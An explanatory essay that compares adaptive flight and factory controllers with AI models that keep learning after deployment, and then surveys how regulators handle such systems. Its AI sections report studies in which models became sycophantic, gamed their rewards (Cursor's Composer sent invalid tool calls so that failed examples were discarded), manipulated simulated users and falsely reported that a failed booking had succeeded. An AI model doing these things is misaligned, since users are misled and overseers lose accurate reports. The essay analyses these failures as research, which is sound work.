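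*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests with one of the two movable tail surfaces frozen. These surfaces control both pitch and roll. With one stuck, a pitch command produced only half the intended pitching effect and also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Without a failure, both gave a 2 for precise tracking.

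| Stuck position of the tail surface | Pilot | Rating without adaptation | Rating with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal setting | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Normal setting | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation produced no consistent improvement. Pilot A noticed a quicker pitch response and less unwanted roll in one case, and the flight data show about 30 per cent less roll from a pitch command. Pilot B encountered roll oscillations in two cases.

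In the first row, Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 without help from the network, apparently because the pilot had learned to move the stick diagonally. That left little for the network to improve. NASA had asked the team to show that adaptation could raise the handling by a whole level, but ratings below 4 are already in the best level.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll oscillations to one weight, which fed roll information into the pitch controller. This weight reduced an unwanted pitching motion, as intended, but distorted the roll response. A larger value for another weight, still within its limit, would have corrected the distortion, but the network never learned it because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation.

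The engineers had set the dead zones at 120 per cent of the errors they saw in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. That kept the network from learning from small, unimportant errors, but it also hid an oscillation that a pilot found objectionable. A smaller dead zone would have exposed the oscillation but also made the network more sensitive to everything else. The team would have had to find a compromise by testing, much as it would when choosing a fixed gain.

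Adaptation did better when the failure affected stability directly. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a test of the same aircraft with a simulated failure that made it less stable in pitch, in which adaptation improved its stability margins. Both F-15 tests compared adaptation with the existing fixed controller, not with one redesigned to tolerate the failures, so they do not show whether adaptation was necessary.

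### Tuning once in factories

Factories have mostly settled on a compromise in which the controller adapts on request and then keeps its settings fixed. Most industrial loops use PID controllers, which are PI controllers that can also respond to the error's rate of change. In a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, Desborough and Miller of Honeywell found that 97 per cent were PID controllers. Such a controller has only three main settings, and an automatic tuner can choose them from a short experiment.

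Åström and Hägglund published the best-known method in 1984, in *Automatic Tuning of Simple Regulators with Specifications on Phase and Amplitude Margins*. The tuner temporarily replaces the controller with a relay, a switch that sends a command of +d or −d depending on the sign of the error. This usually makes the plant oscillate steadily with some amplitude A. The highest proportional gain at which the loop would be stable is then approximately

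4d/(πA).

For the example plant with its two lags, a relay command of 1 unit in each direction produces a swing of about 0.08 units when b is 1. The formula then gives a limit of about 16, close to the exact value of 16.2. If b is 10, the swing is ten times as large, so the estimated limit falls to about 1.6. Setting the gain to a quarter of the estimated limit therefore gives roughly k = 4/b, as in the gain schedule, but without measuring b. Five oscillations at 1.4 cycles per second take less than four seconds.

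The MH-96 searched for the same limit throughout every flight, whereas the relay tuner searches for it only once, after an operator has decided that a small oscillation is acceptable. The relay also excites the plant at the frequency that matters most for stability, so the tuner does not have to learn from whatever signals the plant happens to produce.

A continuous tuner has to work through long quiet periods, faulty sensors, stuck valves and unusual disturbances, and it needs extra software to decide when its data are good enough. Such tuners were still commercially practical, since ASEA in Sweden and Foxboro in the United States sold self-tuning controllers in the 1980s. But a tuner that runs on request and then stops leaves behind an ordinary fixed controller, which staff can inspect, adjust or return to its old settings. These differences probably explain much of why tuning on request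 became common in PID controllers while continuous adaptation remained more specialised. This explanation is based on engineering practice, though, as Honeywell's survey recorded which controllers factories used but not why they chose them.

The tuner does not detect later changes, so someone has to run the test again if a valve wears or the plant switches to a different product. Engineers can also run the test at several operating points and store the results as a gain schedule.

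### Robots trained for many conditions

Learned robot controllers can also either use one compromise for all conditions or estimate the current ones. Engineers often train the neural network that chooses a robot's actions, called a policy, in simulation while randomly varying friction, weight, motor strength and terrain. If the policy receives only the robot's present state, it has to learn behaviour that works tolerably across all these conditions, as a fixed robust controller does. If it also receives recent movements and commands, it can estimate the current conditions.

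Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots*. They trained a policy for a four-legged robot in two stages. In the first, the policy received a compressed description of the true conditions, taken from the simulator. In the second, they trained another network to estimate that description from the last half-second of the robot's states and actions. On the real robot, the policy used this estimate, and both networks' weights stayed fixed.

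Their simulated tests gave the following success rates:

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Policy using the learned estimate | 73.5% |
| Single policy trained to tolerate all conditions | 62.4% |
| Policy using direct estimates of the physical parameters | 56.5% |
| Adaptive policy with its estimate held constant | 52.1% |

The learned estimate provided about four-fifths of the benefit of knowing the true conditions. But the table also supports the case for robustness, because two of the policies that relied on an estimate did worse than the one trained to work without one. The adaptive policy's performance fell by more than 20 percentage points when its estimate was held constant, because the policy had learned in training to depend on it.

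Direct estimation may have done poorly because different combinations of friction, weight and motor strength can produce nearly the same movement, and half a second of data may not be enough to tell them apart. The more successful network didn't need to separate them, because it estimated only a compressed description that the policy had learned to use for choosing actions.

*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, by O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), keeps more of classical adaptive control. The researchers trained a network on 12 minutes of drone flight data to produce a set of basic aerodynamic force patterns. The network's weights then stayed fixed, while an adaptive law with leakage adjusted the proportions in which the controller combined the patterns. In a wind tunnel, in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, the drone followed its path more accurately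 than with the conventional nonlinear and adaptive controllers tested.

This design limits what can drift because Neural-Fly changes only a small number of coefficients in flight. If a network changed all its weights, noise could move them in thousands of directions. Neural-Fly's training also produces patterns that the changing wind is likely to excite, but the system can represent only forces that those patterns can describe.

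### Adapting with frozen weights

A recurrent network, which takes part of its output back as input at the next step, can also adapt without any update law. The returned values act as its memory. In *RAPTOR* (2025), Eschmann, Albani and Loianno trained a recurrent policy with only 2,084 weights to fly many kinds of quadrotor. They trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trained one network to imitate them all. With its weights frozen, this network flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms.

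The aircraft varied 75-fold in weight and also had different motors, frames and propellers. The result shows that one small frozen network can adapt across a wide range of plants, but not how much of that range a policy without memory could have covered.

Rantzer's controller for the plant with the unknown sign adapts in the same way. Its gain of 2, threshold of zero and formula for the running sum are all constants, like frozen weights. The controller still finds the right response for either sign of b because the running sum stores the evidence it has collected.

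This is an adaptive controller by the definition used for aircraft and factories, because the running sum sets the sign of the gain and changes with measurements of the plant. Freezing the weights of a network with memory therefore fixes how it learns from recent data, but two copies with identical weights can still respond differently to the same input if their histories differ. Engineers testing such a network have to vary its history as well as its present conditions.

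Frozen weights make some failures easier to handle. Resetting the memory returns the network to a known state, whereas restoring a network that has changed its weights requires a saved copy of the old ones. Engineers can also limit how long the memory lasts. The estimator on the four-legged robot uses only the last half-second of data, so old data cannot delay it for longer than that, whereas they can delay Rantzer's running sum for longer. But the estimator has to recompute repeatedly what a longer memory would have retained.

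## What goes wrong when AI models keep learning in use?

A chatbot can adapt with frozen weights, much as those robot policies do. It runs on a language model, a neural network that generates text, and everything earlier in a conversation affects what the model writes next. Developers can extend this effect to later conversations by storing notes about a user and adding them to the model's input. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the chatbot Claude's memory as a separate database of this kind, and points out that frontier models' weights stay frozen after release.

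Continual learning repeatedly changes a model's weights after deployment, using data from its use. With periodic retraining, the developer collects user data, trains a new version and tests it before release, so the model in use stays the same between releases. Continuous updating changes the weights while people are using the model.

In 2026, most deployed systems rely on memory and periodic retraining. S&P Global reports that most generative AI systems do not update their weights during use. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* explains that memory takes comparatively few resources and is easy to reverse. Before teams routinely let a deployed model change its own weights, they would need good solutions to problems such as forgetting, poisoned data and undoing a bad update.

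The coding-tool company Cursor comes closer to continuous updating. It can release new weights for its Composer model every five hours, but the weights stay fixed between releases. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has acquired Cursor. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026) reports that Musk promised weekly improvements to the Grok model from user feedback, though these need not involve new weights.

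### Training on user approval

The X-15's adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, lowered its gain when its filter detected a certain frequency, whether an approaching instability or the pilot's stick movements caused it. User ratings can mislead in a similar way, because people may give a thumbs-up to a correct answer or to one that merely pleases them.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

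This was a batch update, and the model did not learn from the conversations that followed its release. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The problem therefore came from what OpenAI trained the model on and how it tested the result, and updating less often would not have fixed it.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a poor check because it measured approval, which the training had also rewarded. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then added sycophancy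 tests to its release process.

It is less certain how much of this the ratings caused. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new reward, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time.

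In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied one reward at a time. They studied Meta's AI chatbot, where users can mark a message with a heart, called a Love reaction. About one message in a thousand receives one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Users received one of the three at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

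| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart, or Love reaction, as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the largest weight on Love, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye at every turn to people who had not finished. Han and colleagues found that a smaller weight avoided this repetition, although farewells still became more common. They suggest rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is already high.

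The versions differed only in the weight on Love, so the test gives stronger evidence than OpenAI's account does that a reward based on approval can change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways. But the test did not measure sycophancy.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how training can amplify a bias in ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to people's choices between responses, then trains the language model to score well on it. To a first approximation, this training makes the model agree with users' beliefs more often if agreeing responses already receive a higher average reward than other responses.

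A small bias in people's preferences can make a model agree with them much more often. Suppose that people prefer an agreeing answer to an otherwise equal one 55 times in 100. A standard reward model then gives agreement an extra reward of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty coefficient is β, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, a model that originally agreed 20 per cent of the time would agree about 65 per cent of the time after training. This is the author's own example and assumes that nothing else affects the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing.

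The bias toward agreeable responses in real ratings seems to be small. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between chatbot responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. It also depended on who was choosing. When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, voters on an open website favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while annotators in a project designed to capture diverse values favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. These results weaken the theory that people generally teach models to flatter them, but don't refute it, because training can amplify a small preference.

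Sycophancy can also increase without any change to the weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions that invited unwarranted agreement, with a profile of the user before each one. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model using grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy, which they had picked as likely to cause the problem. This raised inappropriate agreement by only about 3 points compared with instructions that suppressed those values. The two experiments differ too much to compare the causes directly, but they show that a developer who freezes the weights and adds memory still has to test for sycophancy.

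### Forgetting what the new data leave out

An adaptive controller that holds a system steady may receive too little information to keep its estimates correct. Fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on new data, can have a similar problem. If the new data contain no harmful requests, the training error does not measure whether the model still refuses them, so nothing corrects the weights if that ability weakens. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

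In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the researchers tried all six task orders. They then sent the models 240 harmful requests. On average, the share answered harmfully rose from 52.1 to 68.7 per cent for Mistral and from 5.8 to 33.5 per cent for Llama.

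The order of the tasks made a large difference. When Llama learned the science questions first, its rate of harmful answers rose only to 10.4 per cent after that task, but when it learned them last, its final rate averaged 47.7 per cent. The final behaviour therefore depended on the training history, as the gain does in a simple adaptive controller. Three rounds of code alone also raised the rate, by 17.5 percentage points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama, so the damage did not require varied tasks.

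Scores on the earlier tasks fell by at most 2.3 points on average from their peaks, so a developer who checked only those scores would have seen almost no sign of a problem and concluded that the model had forgotten very little. Tracking error is a similarly poor indicator of weight drift in neural-network flight controllers.

The researchers tried two remedies that mixed 500 safety examples into the training data for each task. Replay trained the model on suitable answers, including refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. Distillation trained it to reproduce the original model's output probabilities on the same examples. The table shows averages over three of the task orders. The harmless requests resembled harmful ones, so a cautious model may refuse them by mistake.

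| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Fine-tuning on the tasks alone made both models less likely to refuse requests of any kind. This had a benefit for Llama, which originally refused nearly three-quarters of the harmless requests. Replay supplies the missing variety, as a probing signal does for a controller, but it also disturbs normal operation, in this case by causing unnecessary refusals. Distillation pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour, much as leakage returns the Space Launch System's adaptive factor to 1. This is useful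 only if the earlier behaviour was good. Mistral's was not, and the model still answered almost half of the harmful requests.

Other recent papers also conclude that training on harmless data can weaken safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that LLaMA-2-7B and a Mistral model gave more harmful answers after training on mathematics problems, sentiment classification or code, and that adding harmful examples increased them further. It treated the loss of safety as forgetting and tested a form of distillation, which led to fewer harmful answers but more unnecessary refusals than ordinary fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that the weakening is a structural property of fine-tuning, and proposes choosing training examples by the weight changes they would cause.

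Deliberate attacks are a further risk. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 100 adversarial examples can undo extensive safety training. A company that trains on user data has to assume that some users will try to supply such examples, whereas the wind and sensor noise that disturb a controller are not deliberate.

The oscillation in a burst can correct the controller's estimates, but a chatbot's harmful answer doesn't correct the model unless someone recognises it and labels it as a mistake. A user who wanted the harmful answer may even give it a thumbs-up.

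Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things. In 2024 Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks trained on long series of tasks got worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. Repeatedly resetting a small fraction of little-used units prevented this. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models still learned their third task well, but three tasks are too few to tell whether a language model would lose this ability over years of updates.

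### When a model changes its own data

A plant model fitted to data may be accurate only under the controller that was running when the data was collected. A reward model can fail in a similar way, because people's reactions to one chatbot may not predict how they will react to its successor.

Han and colleagues first tested their reward model on ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none of which the company had trained directly for Love reactions. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in Love reactions. In those data, a farewell usually came when the user was ready to leave, but once training made farewells common, they also appeared in the middle of conversations, where they were unhelpful. The reward model still correctly predicted more Love reactions, but it had become a worse measure of whether the answers were good.

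A model can also affect which data its developers collect, as happened at Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that turns programmers' responses into rewards for Cursor's model, Composer. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and the developers at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to send an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the developers would then discard the example instead of counting it as a failure. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

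Another part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Editing rates began to fall steeply. The developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Neither company measured whether its model changed the users themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied that possibility with simulated users. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated ratings of its latest conversations. In one setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. Those who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely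 to go ahead.

In a simulated therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving most other users appropriate advice. An average over all users could easily hide this harmful behaviour.

Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the manipulation. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

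Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic, including the one where harmful choices lead to good experiences. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation under such conditions, but they cannot show how common it would be with real users.

### Updating faster than anyone can check

Each update to Composer starts with billions of tokens (pieces of words or code) from conversations with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the model for significant regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The process takes about five hours. Cursor also updates Tab, its model that suggests code as the programmer types, and reports that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes only 1.5 to 2 hours.

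Jackson and colleagues update the model frequently so that the training data comes from the same version they are training, or nearly the same. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. But frequent updates leave less time to find out what each one has done.

OpenAI took about three days after it began releasing the GPT-4o update to recognise the problem and make its first correction. A system updated every five hours could go through 14 versions in that time. Some faults take much longer to appear. Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw in the code might stay hidden for three months, during which Cursor could release more than 400 versions.

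Detecting rare faults also requires a lot of data. In the Meta trial, each version answered a million prompts, yet the 95 per cent confidence interval for the smaller increase in Love reactions ran from 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. A similar increase in a harmful behaviour that affects one message in a thousand would be about as hard to detect, even if someone correctly labelled every case.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose each version of a model scores 0.1 points lower on a safety test than the one before, a drop too small to count as a significant regression. After 100 updates, or about three weeks on a five-hour cycle, the model has lost 10 points. Comparing new versions with a fixed earlier one would reveal the drift. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether Cursor does this.

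They argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, so each attempt becomes a bug report. This is convincing when the fault annoys users, as it presumably would if a coding assistant stopped making edits. It is much less convincing for sycophancy, since the users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it.

There is little evidence so far that updating a model quickly causes failures in itself. Composer's broken tool calls and unnecessary questions came from mistakes in how Cursor collected data and calculated rewards, and the same problems could have appeared with slower training. Frequent releases also let developers fix problems quickly. The comparison with a fast adaptive controller identifies a plausible risk, but none of these cases shows a model becoming unstable because its developer updated it too often.

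### The cost of leaving a model frozen

A frozen model becomes out of date as its surroundings change. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* argues that new tools and problems keep appearing, so no fixed set of training data can cover everything in advance.

Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of factory data from Bosch covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without becoming worse at the older ones, which remained in production, and the machines generated too much data to keep it all. Methods designed to prevent forgetting reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives that included fine-tuning, online learning and separate models for each configuration. The result is good evidence for updating without forgetting, but it does not isolate the effect of never updating. Such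 methods have also reached the market. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes image-recognition software that adapts to changes on a production line.

For language models, the measured benefits are smaller or harder to interpret. In tests with users, real-time training of Composer increased the share of edits that programmers kept by 2.28 per cent, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent and cut response times by 10.3 per cent. The new version of Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the number of opportunities for suggestions stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent, so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

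*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on what people write after an answer, rather than on approval ratings. A follow-up message often indicates how the answer should have been different, and the method trains the model to respond that way from the start. Training on real conversations improved the model's results on standard tests of alignment and instruction following, without making it worse at other things. This was a batch experiment, so it did not test what happens when the model's new behaviour shapes the next round of conversations.

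Memory can supply new facts without changing the weights, but it may be a poor way to acquire a skill. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether models improve at Earthborne Rangers, a complex and fairly obscure game, when they play it repeatedly and take notes. In July 2026, leading models showed no improvement over 30 games. By October, GPT-6 Astra got perfect scores in more than half of its attempts, but Epoch AI found that it did so by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI has since banned the card.

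### Where the comparison with control breaks down

Developers have no agreed equivalent of a stability margin for a language model. They can count harmful answers in a test, but the count does not show how much more training would make the model's behaviour unacceptable. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, an evaluation of a fixed model stays valid until the next update. If the weights change continuously, people are no longer using the model that the evaluators tested.

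A measurement inside the network might eventually serve as a margin, but one promising candidate has already failed. Earlier research found that a single pattern of internal activity, the refusal direction, largely controlled whether a model refused a request. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far this direction moved during training, on a scale where 1 means no change. In Mistral, the score fell to 0.74 after training on the tasks alone and to 0.72 after training with replay. These scores are almost the same, yet the model trained on the tasks alone answered about 70 per cent of the harmful requests and the one trained with replay answered 1 per cent, so the measurement did not show which model would still refuse.

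The number of parameters makes such measurements harder to interpret. The controller for the vibrating aluminium strip had 30 adjustable coefficients, and even those could drift. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained only a small set of added weights, but by the author's calculation this still meant adjusting about 13.6 million numbers for each task, and full retraining changes billions. An engineer can choose a safe upper limit for one gain by analysing the plant, but limits on individual weights are little help in predicting what a language model will write.

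Learning can also change a model's goals. In a model-reference controller, adaptation changes the gains but not the desired response. A language model has no such separate reference, so training on a poor reward can change its goals as well as its skills. In another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot tried to book tickets but the booking tool failed. It learned through training to tell users that the booking had succeeded, and their ratings went up.

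## How do regulators and developers handle systems that learn in service?

Regulators usually approve a product based on tests of one version, but a system that keeps learning in service gradually diverges from the tested version. If 300 aircraft left the factory with identical software and each kept learning from its own flights, they would soon have 300 different controllers, none of which anyone had tested.

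Under most rules in late 2026, regulators avoid the problem of systems that learn in service by expecting frozen weights or by approving certain changes in advance. Developers of the largest AI models mostly decide for themselves when a changed model counts as a new one.

### Aviation and frozen models

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes learned AI, which is trained beforehand and stays the same in operation, from learning AI, which continues to change in operation.

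The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, although engineers will need new ways to show compliance. Engineers cannot trace a network's individual weights back to a requirement the way they can trace ordinary software. A manufacturer may collect data in flight, retrain the model and release an update, but each new version must go through safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often manufacturers can update.

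This approach does not work for AI that learns in service because nobody can qualify every version. Assurance would have to cover the learning process itself or form part of the operating environment. The FAA treats such systems as a research topic and suggests they may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. Even with recurrent certification, the system would keep changing between certificates.

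Learning in service also complicates responsibility. Aviation regulation relies on designers taking responsibility for their designs, and the FAA rejects the idea that an AI system can be accountable. The designer of a learning system would presumably have to answer for behaviour the system learned after delivery, perhaps from an airline's data.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) March 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that are "frozen" at approval and excludes online learning. Even for frozen models, EASA said it would initially accept no machine learning in components at the two highest levels of criticality. That would probably rule out a neural network as an airliner's primary flight controller, whether or not it kept learning.

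In June 2026, EASA proposed extending the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). EASA mentioned no change for online learning in the announcement. Reinforcement learning does not require online learning, since a developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before approval.

EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. It has proposed detailed specifications that apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. They begin with supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) included configuration control in AI assurance. This means tracking exactly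 which version is in service, which would be hard with 300 aircraft all learning separately.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for future changes together with the device itself by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA covers in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

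According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the planned modifications, explain how they will be developed, validated and implemented, and assess their impact. Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if every new version finds at least 95 per cent of the bleeds in a test set. This plan would not let the company add tumour detection.

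A plan can include changes that software makes automatically, so the FDA does not require a person to install every update. But the manufacturer has to specify beforehand what will change and how it will validate the result. This requirement suits a series of automatic releases much better than a model whose weights change with every patient.

Validation also takes data. If a new version finds 390 of 400 known bleeds, or 97.5 per cent, the lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval is still just over 95 per cent. A hospital that confirms two bleeds a day would need 200 days to collect 400 fresh cases.

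Under US law, the FDA can approve a plan for changing a device only if the device is also safe and effective without the changes. This condition resembles a requirement for a tested fallback.

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in phases, takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, however, changes to a system that continues to learn and to its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

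Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also take measures against any loops that remain. For example, a lending model that wrongly rejects a group of applicants never receives data on whether they would have repaid, so further training on its own records cannot correct the mistake.

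The exception in Article 43 may be hard to use for open-ended learning. A provider can easily specify that a model will retrain every week, but not what it will have learned by next year. The exception refers to performance as well as to the system, so specifying only the retraining schedule is probably not enough.

### Frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law does not define how much modification is substantial, but large developers have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. It does not require a regulator to test or approve the model before deployment.

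OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by SB 53 and by the EU's rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will revise a model's report if further training changes the model's capabilities, and will check at least every six months whether updates are needed.

A change in capability is a more sensible trigger than the number of changed weights, but someone first has to notice the change. On the five-hour cycle Cursor uses for its coding model, six months would cover nearly 900 releases. The trigger might also miss a change like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which affected how the model responded to people more than what it could do.

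In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

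This proposal is closer to the FAA's idea of assuring the learning process than to approving a version. During reinforcement learning, a model acts, often through software tools, while its weights are changing, so it can do damage before there is a finished version to test.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that issued one command per second could still issue 35 in that time, so it needs to be isolated even if it can be stopped quickly.

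These stages suit a model that moves through them once. A model that learned from its users would need another review after every update, or it would keep changing at the stage where it has the most contact with the public.

### Freezing, monitoring or setting limits

The strictest policy is to freeze the weights and release only tested versions. Its main advantage is that the test results describe the system people are using. Investigators can rerun the exact version involved in an accident, and the developer can restore the previous one. If the model has memory, the tests still have to cover different input histories.

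The main objection to freezing a model is that it delays fixes. Suppose a model handles a million requests a day and has a known fault that affects one request in 10,000. During a 60-day review of the fix, 6,000 more requests would fail. Releasing the fix untested would prevent those failures. But if the fix had a one-in-five chance of introducing a fault in one request in 100, and the developer took three days to notice, the expected number of new failures would also be 6,000. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. A long review is therefore worthwhile when new faults could be common, severe or hard to notice.

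At the other extreme, a developer can let the system learn without fixed limits and monitor the results. Only this policy allows the system to respond fully to a change larger than anyone planned for. In theory, a learning controller can handle some sets of plants that are too varied for any fixed linear controller.

However, monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, and only if someone is measuring it. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations a day, and one in 10,000 contains seriously harmful advice. If an update doubles that rate, the reviewers will find about 24 harmful conversations in four months instead of 12, which is barely enough to be confident that the rate has changed. Software that scans every conversation would be faster, but only for the kinds of harm it can recognise.

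Open-ended learning is easiest to defend where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. The FAA recommends gaining experience with AI in experimental aircraft and small drones before using it in passenger service, and the same reasoning would apply to systems that learn in operation.

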